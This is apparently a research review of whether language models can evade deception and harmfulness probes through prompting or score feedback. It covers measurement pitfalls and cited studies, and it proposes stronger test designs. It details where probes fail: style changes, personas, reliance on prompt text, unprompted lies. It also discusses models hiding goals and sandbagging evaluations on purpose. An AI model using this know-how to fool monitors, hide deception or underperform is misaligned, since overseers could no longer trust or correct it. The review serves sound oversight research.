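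A notice that mentions weapons or attacks could also cause false alarms. *Linear Probes Transfer from Base to Distilled Language Models despite Rotation* (2026) found that probes for harmful requests flagged 29 to 42% of harmless prompts that merely sounded harmful. The notice might make other harmless requests sound harmful too, and the probe would then be less accurate even if the scores of harmful requests didn't change.

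Operators may be able to make evasion harder by using probes built with different methods. *Harmful Intent as a Geometrically Recoverable Feature of LLM Residual Streams* (2026) found a direction for harmful intent in 12 models, but the direction varied with the method used to find it. The direction from the last token was nearly at right angles to the one from the highest values across all tokens, and removing the first left the second essentially intact. A model that lowered its score on one probe might therefore still trigger the other. The paper leaves open whether either direction holds up under adversarial pressure.

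### The nearest evidence

The closest available test uses the immoral-actions monitor in *Cross-Model In-Context Neurofeedback Reveals (Limited) Activation Control in LLMs*, one of six monitors whose scores the models saw after each reply. No model showed a lasting ability to move this monitor's score in the requested direction, with or without a chain of thought.

This is weak evidence about harmfulness probes, because the monitor detects descriptions of immoral behaviour. The model repeats these descriptions after a generic request to say something. Nobody in the conversation asks for help with anything harmful, and the model doesn't intend any harm. Models also represent harmfulness and immorality differently. *Refusal Reads Only a Slice of What the Model Knows* estimates that about 85% of the harm direction lies outside the part of the activations that represents moral content.

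The monitor also reads a prefilled answer, whereas many harmfulness probes read the request. The effect of the instruction itself cancels out in this experiment, so the result would not show even a large drop in the score caused by asking the model to evade the monitor.

Some evidence also points the other way. In the test by Ji-An and colleagues, models easily controlled the morality direction, which came from the same dataset as the immoral-actions monitor. They may have achieved much of that control by choosing different sentences, but a user can do the same by rewording a request.

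Two tests of complete safety systems don't show whether the model lowered a probe's score either, because they counted harmful answers that got past all the safeguards together. In one, red-teamers made about 198,000 attempts against Anthropic's system and found one high-risk vulnerability. In the other, the UK's AI Security Institute found jailbreaks in every round of testing GPT-5.6's cybersecurity safeguards, often within hours.

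A direct test would be fairly simple. Experimenters could put the same notice or evasion instruction before a harmful request in some runs and after it in others, and record the probe's score at the end of the request. Text that comes after the request can't affect that score, so those runs would provide a baseline without it. Putting unrelated text of the same length before the request would show how much of any change comes merely from adding text.

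## What can a change in probe accuracy, or the lack of one, show?

A probe's measured accuracy can fall after someone adds a sentence to the prompt even if the model hides nothing, and it can stay the same even if the model is capable of hiding a great deal. Measured accuracy depends on how the model behaves, what text surrounds its answers, and which labels researchers compare the probe's scores with.

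### When the model stops lying

Suppose researchers write 100 prompts meant to make a model lie and label every answer to them as a lie. Their probe catches 95% of lies and flags 1% of honest answers. At first the model lies every time, so the measured recall is 95%. Then they add an instruction about the probe, and the model answers 20 of the prompts honestly. If the labels stay the same, the expected recall is

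(80 × 0.95 + 20 × 0.01) / 100 = 76.2%

Recall seems to have dropped by 19 points, but the probe still catches 95% of the 80 remaining lies. AUROC also drops, because the 20 honest answers mislabelled as lies score like the other honest answers, so each outscores a correctly labelled one only about half the time. If the AUROC was close to 1, it is now about 0.8 × 1 + 0.2 × 0.5, or 0.90.

Researchers can avoid this mistake by labelling each answer by its content. This is easy with multiple-choice questions. In the sandbagging test, the models' accuracy showed that they had kept answering wrongly.

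The calculation assumes that the probe responds to the lie itself. If it responds to the instruction to lie, the 20 honest answers score as high as the lies, because the instruction is still in the prompt.

| What the probe responds to | Recall with labels from the prompt | Recall with labels from the answers | Honest answers flagged |
|---|---|---|---|
| The lie | 76% | 95% | about 0 of 20 |
| The instruction to lie | 95% | 95% | 19 of 20 |

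In the second row, a fifth of the answers changed from lies to the truth, but the measured recall did not change under either labelling, and the difference would show up only in the false alarms.

Kumar (2026), in *Pressure-Testing Deception Probes in LLMs*, found probes that behave like those in the second row. He told Gemma 3 models to answer factual questions falsely, but they answered correctly anyway in 29 to 41% of cases. His probes distinguished these failed lies from honest answers about as well as they distinguished successful lies from honest answers. The AUROCs for failed and successful lies were 0.999 and 0.998 for the model with 4 billion parameters, and 0.998 and 1.000 for the model with 27 billion.

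Kumar considers two explanations. The probe may detect an intention to deceive, which the model doesn't always carry out, or it may detect only the kind of prompt. He thinks the nearly identical scores favour the second. A test of evasion with a probe that detects only the kind of prompt would probably find no drop in accuracy, whether or not the added instruction changed the model's honesty.

### When the surrounding text changes

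An added instruction also changes the text the model processes, which may affect a probe's output even if the model doesn't follow the instruction. Kumar trained probes on plainly worded answers, then had the models write in eight styles, such as formal academic prose, slang and poetry. For the largest model, mean AUROC fell from 0.993 to 0.485, which is no better than guessing.

None of these style instructions asked the model to hide anything. If the model kept lying, this is still prompted evasion, but it isn't evidence that the model can control its activations on request. To test whether an evasion instruction works through its meaning, researchers would need to compare it with a control instruction of similar length and style, just as the neurofeedback experiments needed control sessions to account for score drift.

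The drop to 0.485 also depends heavily on which layer the probe reads. In a second experiment with the same model and styles, Kumar used layer 34 instead of layer 27, and the ordinary probe had a mean AUROC of about 0.92. Adding four of the styles to its training data raised its AUROC on the other four from 0.921 to 0.983. Kumar concludes that narrow training data caused the collapse, but most of the gap between 0.485 and 0.983 was already gone at layer 34, before he broadened the data. The layer may not be the only difference between the experiments, since the smaller model's AUROC in a robotic style was 0.54 in one and 0.99 in the other.

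Surrounding text can also make honest answers look deceptive. Gupta, Nutter and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, tested two probes from Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues on answers that are false or sound deceptive but aren't meant to mislead anyone. The model gave these answers while being sarcastic, playing a game that called for wrong answers, role-playing a medieval peasant who couldn't know the truth, or translating someone else's deceptive line. The probes often flagged them as deceptive. Adding a sentence about deception to a prompt might also make probes flag ordinary honest answers, and testing the probes only on lies wouldn't reveal this loss of accuracy.

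### Matching the probe to the deception

How well a deception probe works in a new context depends mostly on the prompts used to train it. Natarajan and colleagues trained 2,000 probes on Gemma 2 9B, varying the pair of honest and dishonest instructions, the set of facts, the layer, and the tokens that the probe reads. The instruction pair accounted for 70.6% of the variance in AUROC, compared with 2.7% for the layer, 2.5% for the facts and 0.6% for the tokens. On Llama 3.3 70B, the instruction pair accounted for 71.0%.

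These figures compare different probes on the same answers, so they don't measure how much a prompt added at test time would change a single probe's scores. They show that a probe can easily work well on one kind of deception and fail on another. The probe with the standard instruction pair had an AUROC of 0.984 on a game in which the model has to convince a user of something, but only 0.518 on sandbagging.

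Its lowest result was 0.374, on a set of questions from MASK, a benchmark that puts models under pressure to lie and separately establishes what they believe. *The Truth Was Never Gone*, by Dylan Jayabahu of the University of Waterloo, cites this number as a below-chance result for prompted deception, and it could easily pass for evidence that a prompt made a model hide its lies. But Natarajan and colleagues didn't compare the probe's accuracy before and after adding a prompt. They tested an existing probe on a new dataset, and in 62.6% of pairs it scored the honest answer above the lie. (The same number appears by coincidence in Jayabahu's own experiments, also on Gemma 2 9B, for a different probe and task.)

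On the same answers, a probe trained with a better-matched instruction pair reached 0.697. The pair contrasted telling an inconvenient truth with giving a more convenient answer. Natarajan and colleagues picked this probe because it did best on this dataset, so its score may be somewhat inflated. However, when they repeatedly split the data and picked the best probe on one half, they picked the same one in nine of ten splits. On nine of their ten datasets, probes trained on part of the dataset reached at least 0.993 on the rest, so the models' activations generally did contain the information that the standard probe missed.

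One of their examples suggests how the ranking could have been reversed. The model plays a Boeing spokesperson whose job is to protect the company's reputation. An airline executive asks whether Boeing knew about software problems before the 737 MAX crashes, and the model truthfully says yes. The standard probe flags this answer, while a probe trained on instructions to lie outright does not. Natarajan and colleagues suggest that the standard probe may score honest answers as deceptive when the role calls for a lie. If so, its score depends on whether the answer fits the role rather than whether it is true.

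### Labels that fit two descriptions

Jayabahu created a game in which a probe can completely confuse these two things. The system prompt states a secret bit, 0 or 1, and the user asks for it, claiming to be an ally or a rival. The model is supposed to tell an ally the true bit and a rival the opposite one.

| Who asks | Secret bit | Prescribed answer |
|---|---|---|
| Ally | 0 | 0 |
| Ally | 1 | 1 |
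| Rival | 0 | 1 |
| Rival | 1 | 0 |

A truth probe predicts the secret bit from the activations. The probe alone doesn't show whether an answer is a lie, but a monitor could compare its prediction with the model's answer. If researchers train this probe only on conversations with allies, where the model is honest, the secret bit and the prescribed answer are the same in every example. Training the probe to predict the bit is then the same calculation as training it to predict the prescribed answer, so the resulting probe can be described equally well as predicting either.

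With rivals, the two descriptions lead to opposite conclusions about the probe's accuracy. Let s₁ be the probe's score on a random rival trial where the bit is 1, and s₀ its score on one where the bit is 0. As a detector of the truth, its AUROC is

A(truth) = P(s₁ > s₀) + ½ P(s₁ = s₀)

The prescribed answer is 1 exactly when the bit is 0, so the positive and negative cases trade places:

A(prescribed) = P(s₀ > s₁) + ½ P(s₀ = s₁)

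Either one score is higher or the two are equal, so these probabilities cover every case and the two AUROCs add up to 1. On the same scores, a probe with an AUROC of 0.1 for the truth has an AUROC of 0.9 for the prescribed answer.

Jayabahu then trained Gemma 2 9B with rewards until it lied on every rival trial tested. At the last layer, the probe trained on ally conversations had an AUROC of 0.006 for the truth, but a probe trained on both ally and rival conversations, with the secret bit as the label, reached 1.000 on the same activations. The first probe's low AUROC therefore didn't show that the model had learned to hide the truth or had stopped representing it. The pattern also appeared without reward training, in Gemma 2 9B and Qwen2.5-14B with only an instruction to deceive rivals. The probes trained on ally conversations had AUROCs of 0.015 and 0.019, and those trained on both kinds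 reached 1.000.

The better probes had about twice as many training examples, so separating the two labels may not explain the whole improvement. They also needed labelled examples of the model deceiving a rival, which an operator may not have. And because the prompt states the secret bit, the probe could simply be reading a copy of it. In a version where the model must work out the bit by comparing two quantities, a probe for Gemma 2 9B was at chance up to layer 16 but reached 1.000 in later layers, so simple copying is unlikely there.

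Some probes trained on ally conversations don't reverse. Two reward-trained models gave rivals the same answer whatever the bit was, and their probes still had AUROCs of 0.815 and 0.969 for the truth. So the ambiguity doesn't determine which label a probe will follow. Jayabahu doesn't claim that the ambiguity explains the 0.374 or any other published failure, but it is a reason not to treat a score below chance as proof that a model has hidden something.

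Deception probes trained on paired instructions have a milder form of the problem. Each training or test case has one label for whether the prompt asked for a lie and another for whether the model told one. In cases where the dishonest instruction calls for a lie, if the two instructions are equally common, the labels agree at the rate

agreement = ½ × [(1 − lies under the honest instruction) + lies under the dishonest instruction]

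In Jayabahu's game, Llama 3.1 8B lied in 11.8% of cases under one honest instruction and 68.8% under the dishonest one. The label for the instruction therefore agreed with the label for whether the model lied in ½ × (0.882 + 0.688), or 78.5%, of cases. Gemma 2 9B always obeyed both instructions, so its two labels always agreed, and no test on its answers could show which one the probe had learned. Cases where the labels disagree are more informative. In Kumar's failed lies, for example, the model was told to lie but did not, and the probes' outputs matched the instruction.

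### Refitting the probe after changing the prompt

A comparison of prompts can give different results depending on whether researchers train a new probe for each prompt or reuse one. Jayabahu gave Llama 3.1 8B 15 versions of the instruction to deceive rivals, from a mild hint to a strict demand, without changing the model's weights. When he trained one truth probe on a reference prompt and applied it unchanged to the other 14, the AUROCs with rivals ranged from 0.875 to 1.000. When he trained a new probe on the ally conversations for each prompt, they ranged from 0.080 to 1.000. The low AUROCs from the new probes are therefore weak evidence that some wordings made the truth much harder to read.

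The two methods differed most on one prompt, where the refitted probe had an AUROC of 0.080 and the frozen one 0.986. Both scored the same rival trials, and both had classified the bit correctly in every held-out ally conversation. Testing the probes on additional honest conversations of the same kind would therefore not have shown which one to trust. How often the model lied doesn't explain the refitted probe's low AUROC, because under another prompt the model lied to rivals almost exactly as often, about 80% of the time, and the refitted probe had an AUROC of 0.998.

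Operators should usually look at the frozen probe, because they don't retrain a deployed monitor each time a user adds a sentence to the prompt. But a frozen probe can also fail because it doesn't transfer to a different version of the task. Jayabahu trained a probe on the game with a stated bit, and it fell to 0.282 on the version where the model has to work out the bit. New probes trained on that version reached 1.000.

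The two kinds of probe therefore test different things. If an evasion instruction lowers the frozen probe's recall, researchers can train a new probe on correctly labelled lies and honest answers produced under that instruction. If the new probe detects the lies well, the information is still in the activations, but the frozen probe no longer detects it reliably. If the new probe also fails, the model may have removed the signal, but the researchers would still have to rule out that it stopped lying or that the new probe had too little training data.

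### When accuracy doesn't fall

If a probe starts out nearly perfect, its AUROC can stay almost the same even when the scores change a lot. Suppose the scores of lies and honest answers follow bell curves of equal width, with averages 5 standard deviations apart. The AUROC is 0.9998, and recall at a 1% false-positive rate is 99.6%. If an instruction then lowers the lies' scores by 1.7 standard deviations, the AUROC is still 0.99, but recall is only about 83%. Many layers in the sandbagging test started out this close to perfect, so a shift of this kind could have gone unnoticed there. A weak probe, by contrast, has little accuracy to lose. Natarajan and colleagues, for example, found one at 0.518 on sandbagging.

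A probe can also stay accurate because it relies on text that the added instruction leaves in place. *Linear probes rely on textual evidence* reports tests of linear probes for sandbagging, sycophancy (telling users what they want to hear) and bias, in which the system prompt or the chain of thought often revealed the behaviour. Filtering out such text reduced AUROC by 0.08 to 0.38. The researchers also trained models to show the behaviour without mentioning it. On these models, AUROC was 0.51 for sandbagging, compared with 0.89 in the unfiltered tests, and 0.58 for bias, compared with 0.74.

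The trained models lack the revealing text, but they also acquired the behaviour in a different way and may represent it differently. Text alone is therefore a less certain explanation for the fall from 0.89 to 0.51 than for the 8 to 38 points.

If a probe relies on the text of the prompt, a test can miss a model's evasion. Suppose the probe flags scores above 4. An instruction to deceive in the system prompt adds 5 points to the score, and the model's own processing of the lie adds 1. If the model eliminates its own contribution after an evasion instruction, the score only drops from 6 to 5. The probe still flags the answer, so the test finds no evasion even though the model removed all it could. A model that lies without being told to scores only 1, so the probe misses the lie with or without an evasion instruction.

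One way to check for this problem is to compare the probe with a monitor that reads only the text. In *Benchmarking Deception Probes via Black-to-White Performance Boosts*, Parrack, Attubato and Heimersheim compared monitors that could see a probe's score for each token with monitors that could not. They called the improvement from the probe scores "weak but encouraging". This suggests that existing probes added little to what the text already revealed, but it doesn't prove that the probes rely on the text, because a probe and a text monitor may catch the same lies using different evidence.

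A large improvement over a text monitor can also be misleading if the monitor sees less text than the model. Kumar's probe for the 27-billion-parameter model outperformed a simple word-based classifier by 0.522 in AUROC, but the classifier's AUROC was only about 0.48. The classifier evidently didn't see the system prompt, which would have given away the label, whereas the probe read activations from a model that had processed it. A fair comparison would give the text monitor everything the model has read, to test whether the probe detects a signal that the text doesn't contain.

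### Lies that the text doesn't reveal

Probes can nevertheless detect some lies from more than the text. In the clearest example, Hollinsworth and colleagues tested identical denials from two models, one that had a hidden goal and was lying and one that had no such goal and was telling the truth. The two models have different weights, so the probe might have picked up some unrelated difference between them. But probes also mostly did well in their tests on eight trained models, which compared each model's denials of a goal it had with its denials of goals it lacked. Those denials came from the same weights but differed in wording, so neither a difference in weights nor one in wording explains both results.

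Another of their tests kept the prompt the same. They selected multiple-choice questions that a model had answered the same way in ten out of ten attempts, then added a hint pointing to a different answer. When they sampled the same prompt repeatedly, the model kept its original answer in some replies and followed the hint in others. A probe that only recognised the hint would do no better than chance at telling these replies apart. The best probes told them apart almost perfectly on Qwen models with 9 billion or more parameters. A text monitor given the correct answers could also do well here, so the test mainly shows that the probes don't just recognise the prompt.

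These results don't contradict the study of textual evidence, which tested linear probes. The probe that separated the identical denials is a small transformer trained on a far larger and more varied dataset. What we can infer about evasion from a stable AUROC therefore depends on the probe, and a probe that has passed tests like these is a better choice for measuring evasion.

Even with such a probe, a drop in accuracy can be hard to interpret. Hollinsworth and colleagues trained a model to steer questions about computer chips towards a fictional cloud company when the system prompt described the user as an enterprise customer, and to behave like the original model for free-tier users. The model denied having this goal to both groups. At a 2% false-positive rate, the probe flagged 94% of the denials to enterprise customers but only 2% of those to free-tier users. Its AUROC fell from 99.7%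 for enterprise customers to 75% for free-tier users.

A description of the user in the system prompt thus eliminated almost all the detections, a far larger effect than any notice or evasion instruction has had in the tests so far. The effect depended on special training, so the same description probably would not do this to an ordinary model. Hollinsworth and colleagues suggest that with free-tier users the model adopts a persona that, in a sense, believes it has no hidden goal. If so, its denial is not a lie and the low score is correct. But an AUROC of 75% is still well above chance, so some trace of the goal may remain. To tell whether the model is lying to free-tier users, researchers would need evidence of what it believes when it talks to them, and that evidence could not come from the probe they are evaluating.

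## How strong are the tests behind the negative results?

No published test has found that a notice, an evasion instruction or score feedback lets a model reliably lower a deception probe's score. But the tests used only a few wordings, mostly on open models of moderate size that did little reasoning. They are fair evidence that such models can't easily evade probes, and much weaker evidence about whether a stronger model or a better prompt could succeed.

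### What a failed attempt can show

Elicitation is the effort testers make to get a model's best performance. Two teams can test the same model and get very different results because one wrote clearer instructions, allowed more time or supplied better tools. *Frontier Lag* (2026) cites work by METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, in which such choices changed the results on some agentic tasks much more than switching model versions did. *Restricting the Model, Missing the System* (2026) treats any capability evaluation as a lower bound, because someone with a better set-up may get more out of the model.

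An operator who relies on a probe needs an upper bound on the model's ability to evade it, and a few failed attempts don't provide one. Suppose a share p of all possible wordings of an evasion instruction would work. If researchers test n wordings picked at random, the chance that all of them fail is (1 − p)ⁿ. The sandbagging test tried one evasion instruction, and after a single failure p could still be as high as 95% at the 95% confidence level. Ten failures would lower that limit to 26%, and fifty to 6%.

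A model may fail to evade a probe because it can't change the activations that the probe reads, because it doesn't know what to change, or because it doesn't try. Only the first reason would reassure an operator for long, since another prompt could tell the model what to change or give it a reason to try.

Lack of information plausibly explains the sandbagging result, because the instruction described the probe but gave no hint of its direction. It explains the neurofeedback results less well, because Baldelli and colleagues showed the model its score after every reply and, in half of the sessions, also named the concept and suggested an internal strategy.

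Lack of effort is harder to exclude. Baldelli and colleagues ran a willingness check on six models, and 86% of 1,251 replies passed, but a model can agree to a task without putting much effort into it. In the experiment that allowed up to 2,048 tokens of reasoning per turn, GPT-OSS-20B used a median of 20 tokens, and six of the other models had medians between 85 and 372. Only Qwen3.5-9B regularly used the full budget, and the limit cut off about half of its reasoning. Most of the models therefore wrote no more than a few paragraphs of reasoning for each attempt.

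A capable model might also fail these tests on purpose. *Restricting the Model, Missing the System* notes that models can strategically underperform on evaluations. A model that could evade a probe but hid this ability would produce the same null result as a model that couldn't. There is no sign that the open models in these tests deliberately underperformed, but the concern grows as models become more capable.

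### A null result that better elicitation overturned

One well-documented null result in computer security research didn't last. Meta's benchmark CyberSecEval 2 includes tests of whether language models can find and exploit memory flaws in software. According to SC Magazine's *Google framework helps LLMs perform basic vulnerability research*, no model came close to passing these tests in Meta's own experiments.

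In June 2024, Glazunov and Brand of Google's Project Zero reported much better results with a framework called Naptime. The top score rose from 0.05 to 1.00 on the buffer-overflow tests and from 0.24 to 0.76 on the advanced memory-corruption tests. The framework added tools to GPT-4 Turbo, a general-purpose model, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Google's Naptime Framework to Boost Vulnerability Research with AI*. Glazunov and Brand credited the improvement to the agent's design, but thought such tools needed substantial progress before they could have a meaningful impact.

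That progress came quickly. Willison (2024) noted that by November 2024, Naptime's successor Big Sleep, built around Gemini 1.5 Pro, had found an unreported vulnerability in the database software SQLite in time for it to be fixed before release. Irregular's *The Rise of Autonomous Vulnerability Research Capabilities in LLMs* reports that the finalists' systems in DARPA's AI Cyber Challenge detected 86% of the planted vulnerabilities in the final round, up from 37% a year earlier.

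Better models explain part of these later gains, but using more tokens per attempt also helps. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) tested seven models released between August 2024 and February 2026 on a simulated 32-step attack on a corporate network. With 10 million tokens per attempt, the oldest model completed an average of 1.7 steps and the newest 9.8. Across this and a second simulated attack, raising the token limit from 10 million to 100 million improved performance by up to 59%, with no plateau. The evasion experiment with reasoning allowed a model at most about 20,000 reasoning tokens over the whole session.

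Extra computation helps most when a model can check its own work, for example by running code, and barely helps without feedback, according to The Decoder's *UK's AI Security Institute finds standard benchmarks systematically underestimate what AI agents*. A model told only to keep its probe score low can't check whether it is succeeding, so longer reasoning might not help it much. Extra computation seems more likely to help when the model sees its score. Even then, Baldelli and colleagues found small effects in two Qwen models on fixed sentences, and these appeared within a few turns, so it isn't clear that longer sessions would add much.

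The model Mythos Preview didn't complete a simulated attack on industrial control systems, but AISI cautions that this doesn't necessarily show the model is bad at such attacks, because it got stuck on the ordinary IT sections. Tests of probe evasion should also identify where an attempt failed. For example, the model may never have reasoned about the probe, or it may have tried several strategies without changing the probe's score.

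### How the tests compare

The table covers the direct sandbagging test, Nyoma's test of a lie hidden from the user, the two neurofeedback studies with fixed sentences, and the benchmark in which models suppress everyday concepts. It includes only the safety-monitor experiments from Baldelli and colleagues.

| | Sandbagging test | Nyoma | Aoki and colleagues | Baldelli and colleagues | Kowalski and colleagues |
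|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Instructions tried | 1 to evade, 1 notice, 1 remark | 1 to hide the lie | 2 to raise a score | 2 to lower each monitor's score | 1 to suppress a concept |
| Model size (parameters) | 14 and 32 billion | 3.8 and 7 billion | 8–70 billion | 9–32 billion | 4–744 billion |
| Reasoning | Yes | None reported | Off | With and without | Little or none |
| Knowledge of the monitor | Yes, with the notice or evasion instruction | No | Only in a repeat | In half of the sessions | No |
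| Score feedback | No | No | 50 turns | 20 turns, or 10 with reasoning | No |
| Incentive | None stated | Winning a game | A high score | A low or high score | None stated |
| The model's own deception? | Ordered, but the model wrote the answers | Ordered, but the model made up the lie | No deception | Experimenters wrote the lies | No deception |
| Probe quality | AUROC 0.88–1.00 at usable layers | AUROC 1.0 on 35 facts | Mean accuracy 73% | AUROC 0.71–0.82 for deception | Caught nearly all raised concepts in most models |

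No test is strong in every row. The sandbagging test is the only one in which a model was told about a deception probe and wrote its own deceptive answers, but it received no feedback. Baldelli and colleagues gave feedback from deception monitors, but the answers were prefilled and the monitors were rather weak.

Hollinsworth and colleagues' best probes are much stronger, but no one has tested whether prompting can evade them. A fair test should use a probe that strong, since operators would choose one.

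The models also had only weak incentives to evade detection. No test included a warning that a high score would lead to the model's retraining or shutdown, or a goal that the model could reach only by staying undetected.

No model in these tests deceived on its own initiative. This may matter a great deal, because *Scaling Trends for Lie Detector Oversight in Preference Learning* (2026) reports that a lie detector separated instructed deception from truthful replies almost perfectly but barely recognised deception that nobody had asked for. The result held for both Llama models (8 and 70 billion parameters), and training the detector on the model's own replies didn't change it. If the detector already misses most spontaneous deception, a model that deceives unprompted might not need to evade it, and tests with instructed lies show little about how well the detector would work against such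 a model.

All the direct tests used open models, because outsiders can't read the activations of closed ones. Lindsey studied Claude models from inside Anthropic, but only with harmless words. The strongest closed models are therefore untested, although some of their developers run probes on them and could do the experiment. Researchers could still have tested larger open models. Hollinsworth and colleagues trained probes on one with 397 billion parameters, more than twelve times as many as the largest model in the sandbagging test.

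### How large an effect could go unnoticed?

An AUROC from a limited number of cases would come out slightly different with another set of questions. The Hanley–McNeil formula estimates its standard error, the typical size of that variation. For an AUROC of A from n₁ positive and n₀ negative cases,

SE² = [A(1 − A) + (n₁ − 1)(Q₁ − A²) + (n₀ − 1)(Q₂ − A²)] / (n₁ × n₀)

where Q₁ = A / (2 − A) approximates the chance that two random positive cases both outscore one negative case, and Q₂ = 2A² / (1 + A) the chance that one positive case outscores two random negative ones.

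With 100 cases of each kind and an AUROC of 0.90, Q₁ is about 0.818 and Q₂ about 0.853. The formula then gives

SE² = (0.09 + 99 × 0.0082 + 99 × 0.0426) / 10,000 ≈ 0.00051

so the standard error is about 0.023. The difference between two independent conditions has a standard error √2 times as large, about 0.032. For the conventional 5% significance level, the two AUROCs must therefore differ by 1.96 × 0.032, or about 0.06. A real effect has to be larger than this for a test to find it dependably. An instruction that truly lowered the AUROC by 0.06 would escape notice at least half the time, and for an 80% chance of detection the true fall would have to be about 0.11.

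The sandbagging test had about this many cases. At layer 32 of the smaller model, the probe's performance went from 0.88 to 0.87 after the notice. If that figure is an AUROC and the conditions count as independent, the 95% confidence interval for the change runs from −0.08 to +0.06. At the lower end, a fall from 0.88 to 0.80 would roughly halve recall at a 1% false-positive rate, from 25% to 13%, if the scores follow bell curves of equal width. The test therefore can't rule out that the notice roughly halved recall at that layer.

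The evidence about the evasion instruction is better. With that instruction, performance at the same layer rose to 0.95, and the interval for the change, +0.01 to +0.13, excludes a fall. This isn't good evidence of a real rise, though, because the test included 45 comparisons of a layer with and without an addition, and a few would probably be significant at the 5% level by chance.

Researchers can detect smaller effects if they use the same questions in every condition and analyse them in pairs. Some questions produce high scores and others low ones whatever the prompt, and this variation largely cancels when each question serves as its own comparison. If r is the correlation between the two AUROC estimates, the standard error of their difference is

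SE(difference) = SE × √(2 × (1 − r))

If the results in the two conditions have a correlation of 0.8, the standard error of the difference falls from 0.032 to 0.014, and a difference of 0.03 is significant at the 5% level. To detect a difference of 0.02 at that level, researchers would need nearly 1,000 cases of each kind if the conditions were independent, but only about 200 with that correlation. The fellowship researchers apparently reused the same questions in each condition, so a paired analysis of their data may be possible. Aoki and colleagues applied different scoring rules to the same sentences, up to 256 of them, which is one reason they could detect such small effects.

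Many measurements from the same few questions don't make a large sample. Kowalski and colleagues combined 50 sentences with ten concepts but didn't treat the 500 combinations as independent. They estimated uncertainty by repeatedly resampling both the sentences and the concepts, so that one unusual sentence or concept couldn't make the results look more certain than they were.

Measuring recall at a low false-positive rate takes even more data. With 100 honest answers, a threshold that flags 1% of them depends on the one or two highest scores. Even with 1,000 honest answers, only ten score above the threshold.

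### How far to trust the null results

The best reason to take the null results seriously is that, as Baldelli and colleagues point out, score feedback makes the task artificially easy. Even with this help, none of their eight models lowered its average score across the six monitors when instructed to. Evasion would presumably be harder without feedback, at least for a model that had to keep its words the same.

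There is also no sign that control over idle words grows with model size. In the benchmark by Kowalski and colleagues, overall scores don't follow parameter count. Larger models are no better at pushing a concept below its normal level either, which is closer to what evasion requires. On this measure, where a positive d′ means successful suppression, the five smallest models average 0.41 and the five largest −0.05. Larger models may also be easier to monitor, since Hollinsworth and colleagues found that their probes generally worked better on them.

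But the two ways of measuring control give different results about which models have it. In the fixed-sentence experiment, which used scores mostly unrelated to safety, only Qwen3.5-27B, Qwen3.6-27B and Gemma-4-31B showed a measurable effect. Qwen3.6-27B and Gemma-4-31B are among the five lowest-scoring models in the benchmark, which didn't include Qwen3.5-27B. The experiment found more control in the larger model in the Qwen3.5 and Gemma 4 families, where the smaller Qwen3.5-9B and Gemma-4-12B showed no effect. In the Qwen3 family, neither the 14B nor the 32B model showed an effect. A difference in two of three pairs, with effects of at most 1.8 points, doesn't establish a trend, but it slightly weakens the argument that larger models are no more dangerous.

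The researchers don't claim to have measured the upper limit of what models can do. Kowalski and colleagues call their estimates "elicitation floors", and Baldelli and colleagues don't rule out stronger control in larger, more capable models. Aoki and colleagues designed their task so that success would demonstrate control, but they say that failure doesn't rule it out. According to related work discussed by Baldelli and colleagues and by Kowalski and colleagues, fine-tuning has made models evade activation monitors, but prompting has not yet made a model evade a deception probe.

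The null results are therefore better evidence about models like those tested, when they are given an ordinary prompt and can't choose their own words, than about stronger models or determined users.

### What a convincing test should report

A convincing test would first show that the model kept deceiving, by labeling each answer based on what the model said and what it believed. It would also show whether the model tried to evade the probe, because otherwise readers can't distinguish a model that tried and failed from one that ignored the request. For example, a paper could report how often the model's reasoning discussed the probe and what the model attempted.

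Researchers should freeze the probe and its threshold before they add the instruction. They should report recall and the share of honest answers flagged at that threshold, as well as AUROC.

The test also needs a positive control, a case with a known effect. The researchers could lower the recorded scores of the deceptive answers by a known amount and check that their analysis detects the change. This would test only the statistics. To test the elicitation, they could ask the model to raise the signal of an unrelated word while it writes its deceptive answer. If the model can do this but can't lower the deception score, the failure has more to do with deception, or with lowering a signal, than with a poor prompt or a lack of effort. The two Qwen3 models in the sandbagging test had shown control over the signals of unrelated words, but only in a separate copying task.

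Researchers should base the number of cases on the smallest fall in AUROC that would matter to an operator. For an AUROC near 0.90, several hundred paired questions would be a reasonable start. Researchers should also publish confidence intervals instead of only reporting no change. If they try many wordings, they should test the most successful one again on new questions. With 100 cases of each kind, the lowest of 50 independent AUROC estimates would be about 0.05 below the true value on average, even if none of the wordings had any effect.

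Finally, the test should cover several model families and sizes, including the strongest models that developers are willing to test themselves. Researchers should report how many instructions they tried, how much the model could reason and what feedback it received. *Frontier Lag* argues that without such details, a claim about a model's capabilities is only a claim about one testing configuration. The same applies to a claim that a model can't evade a probe.
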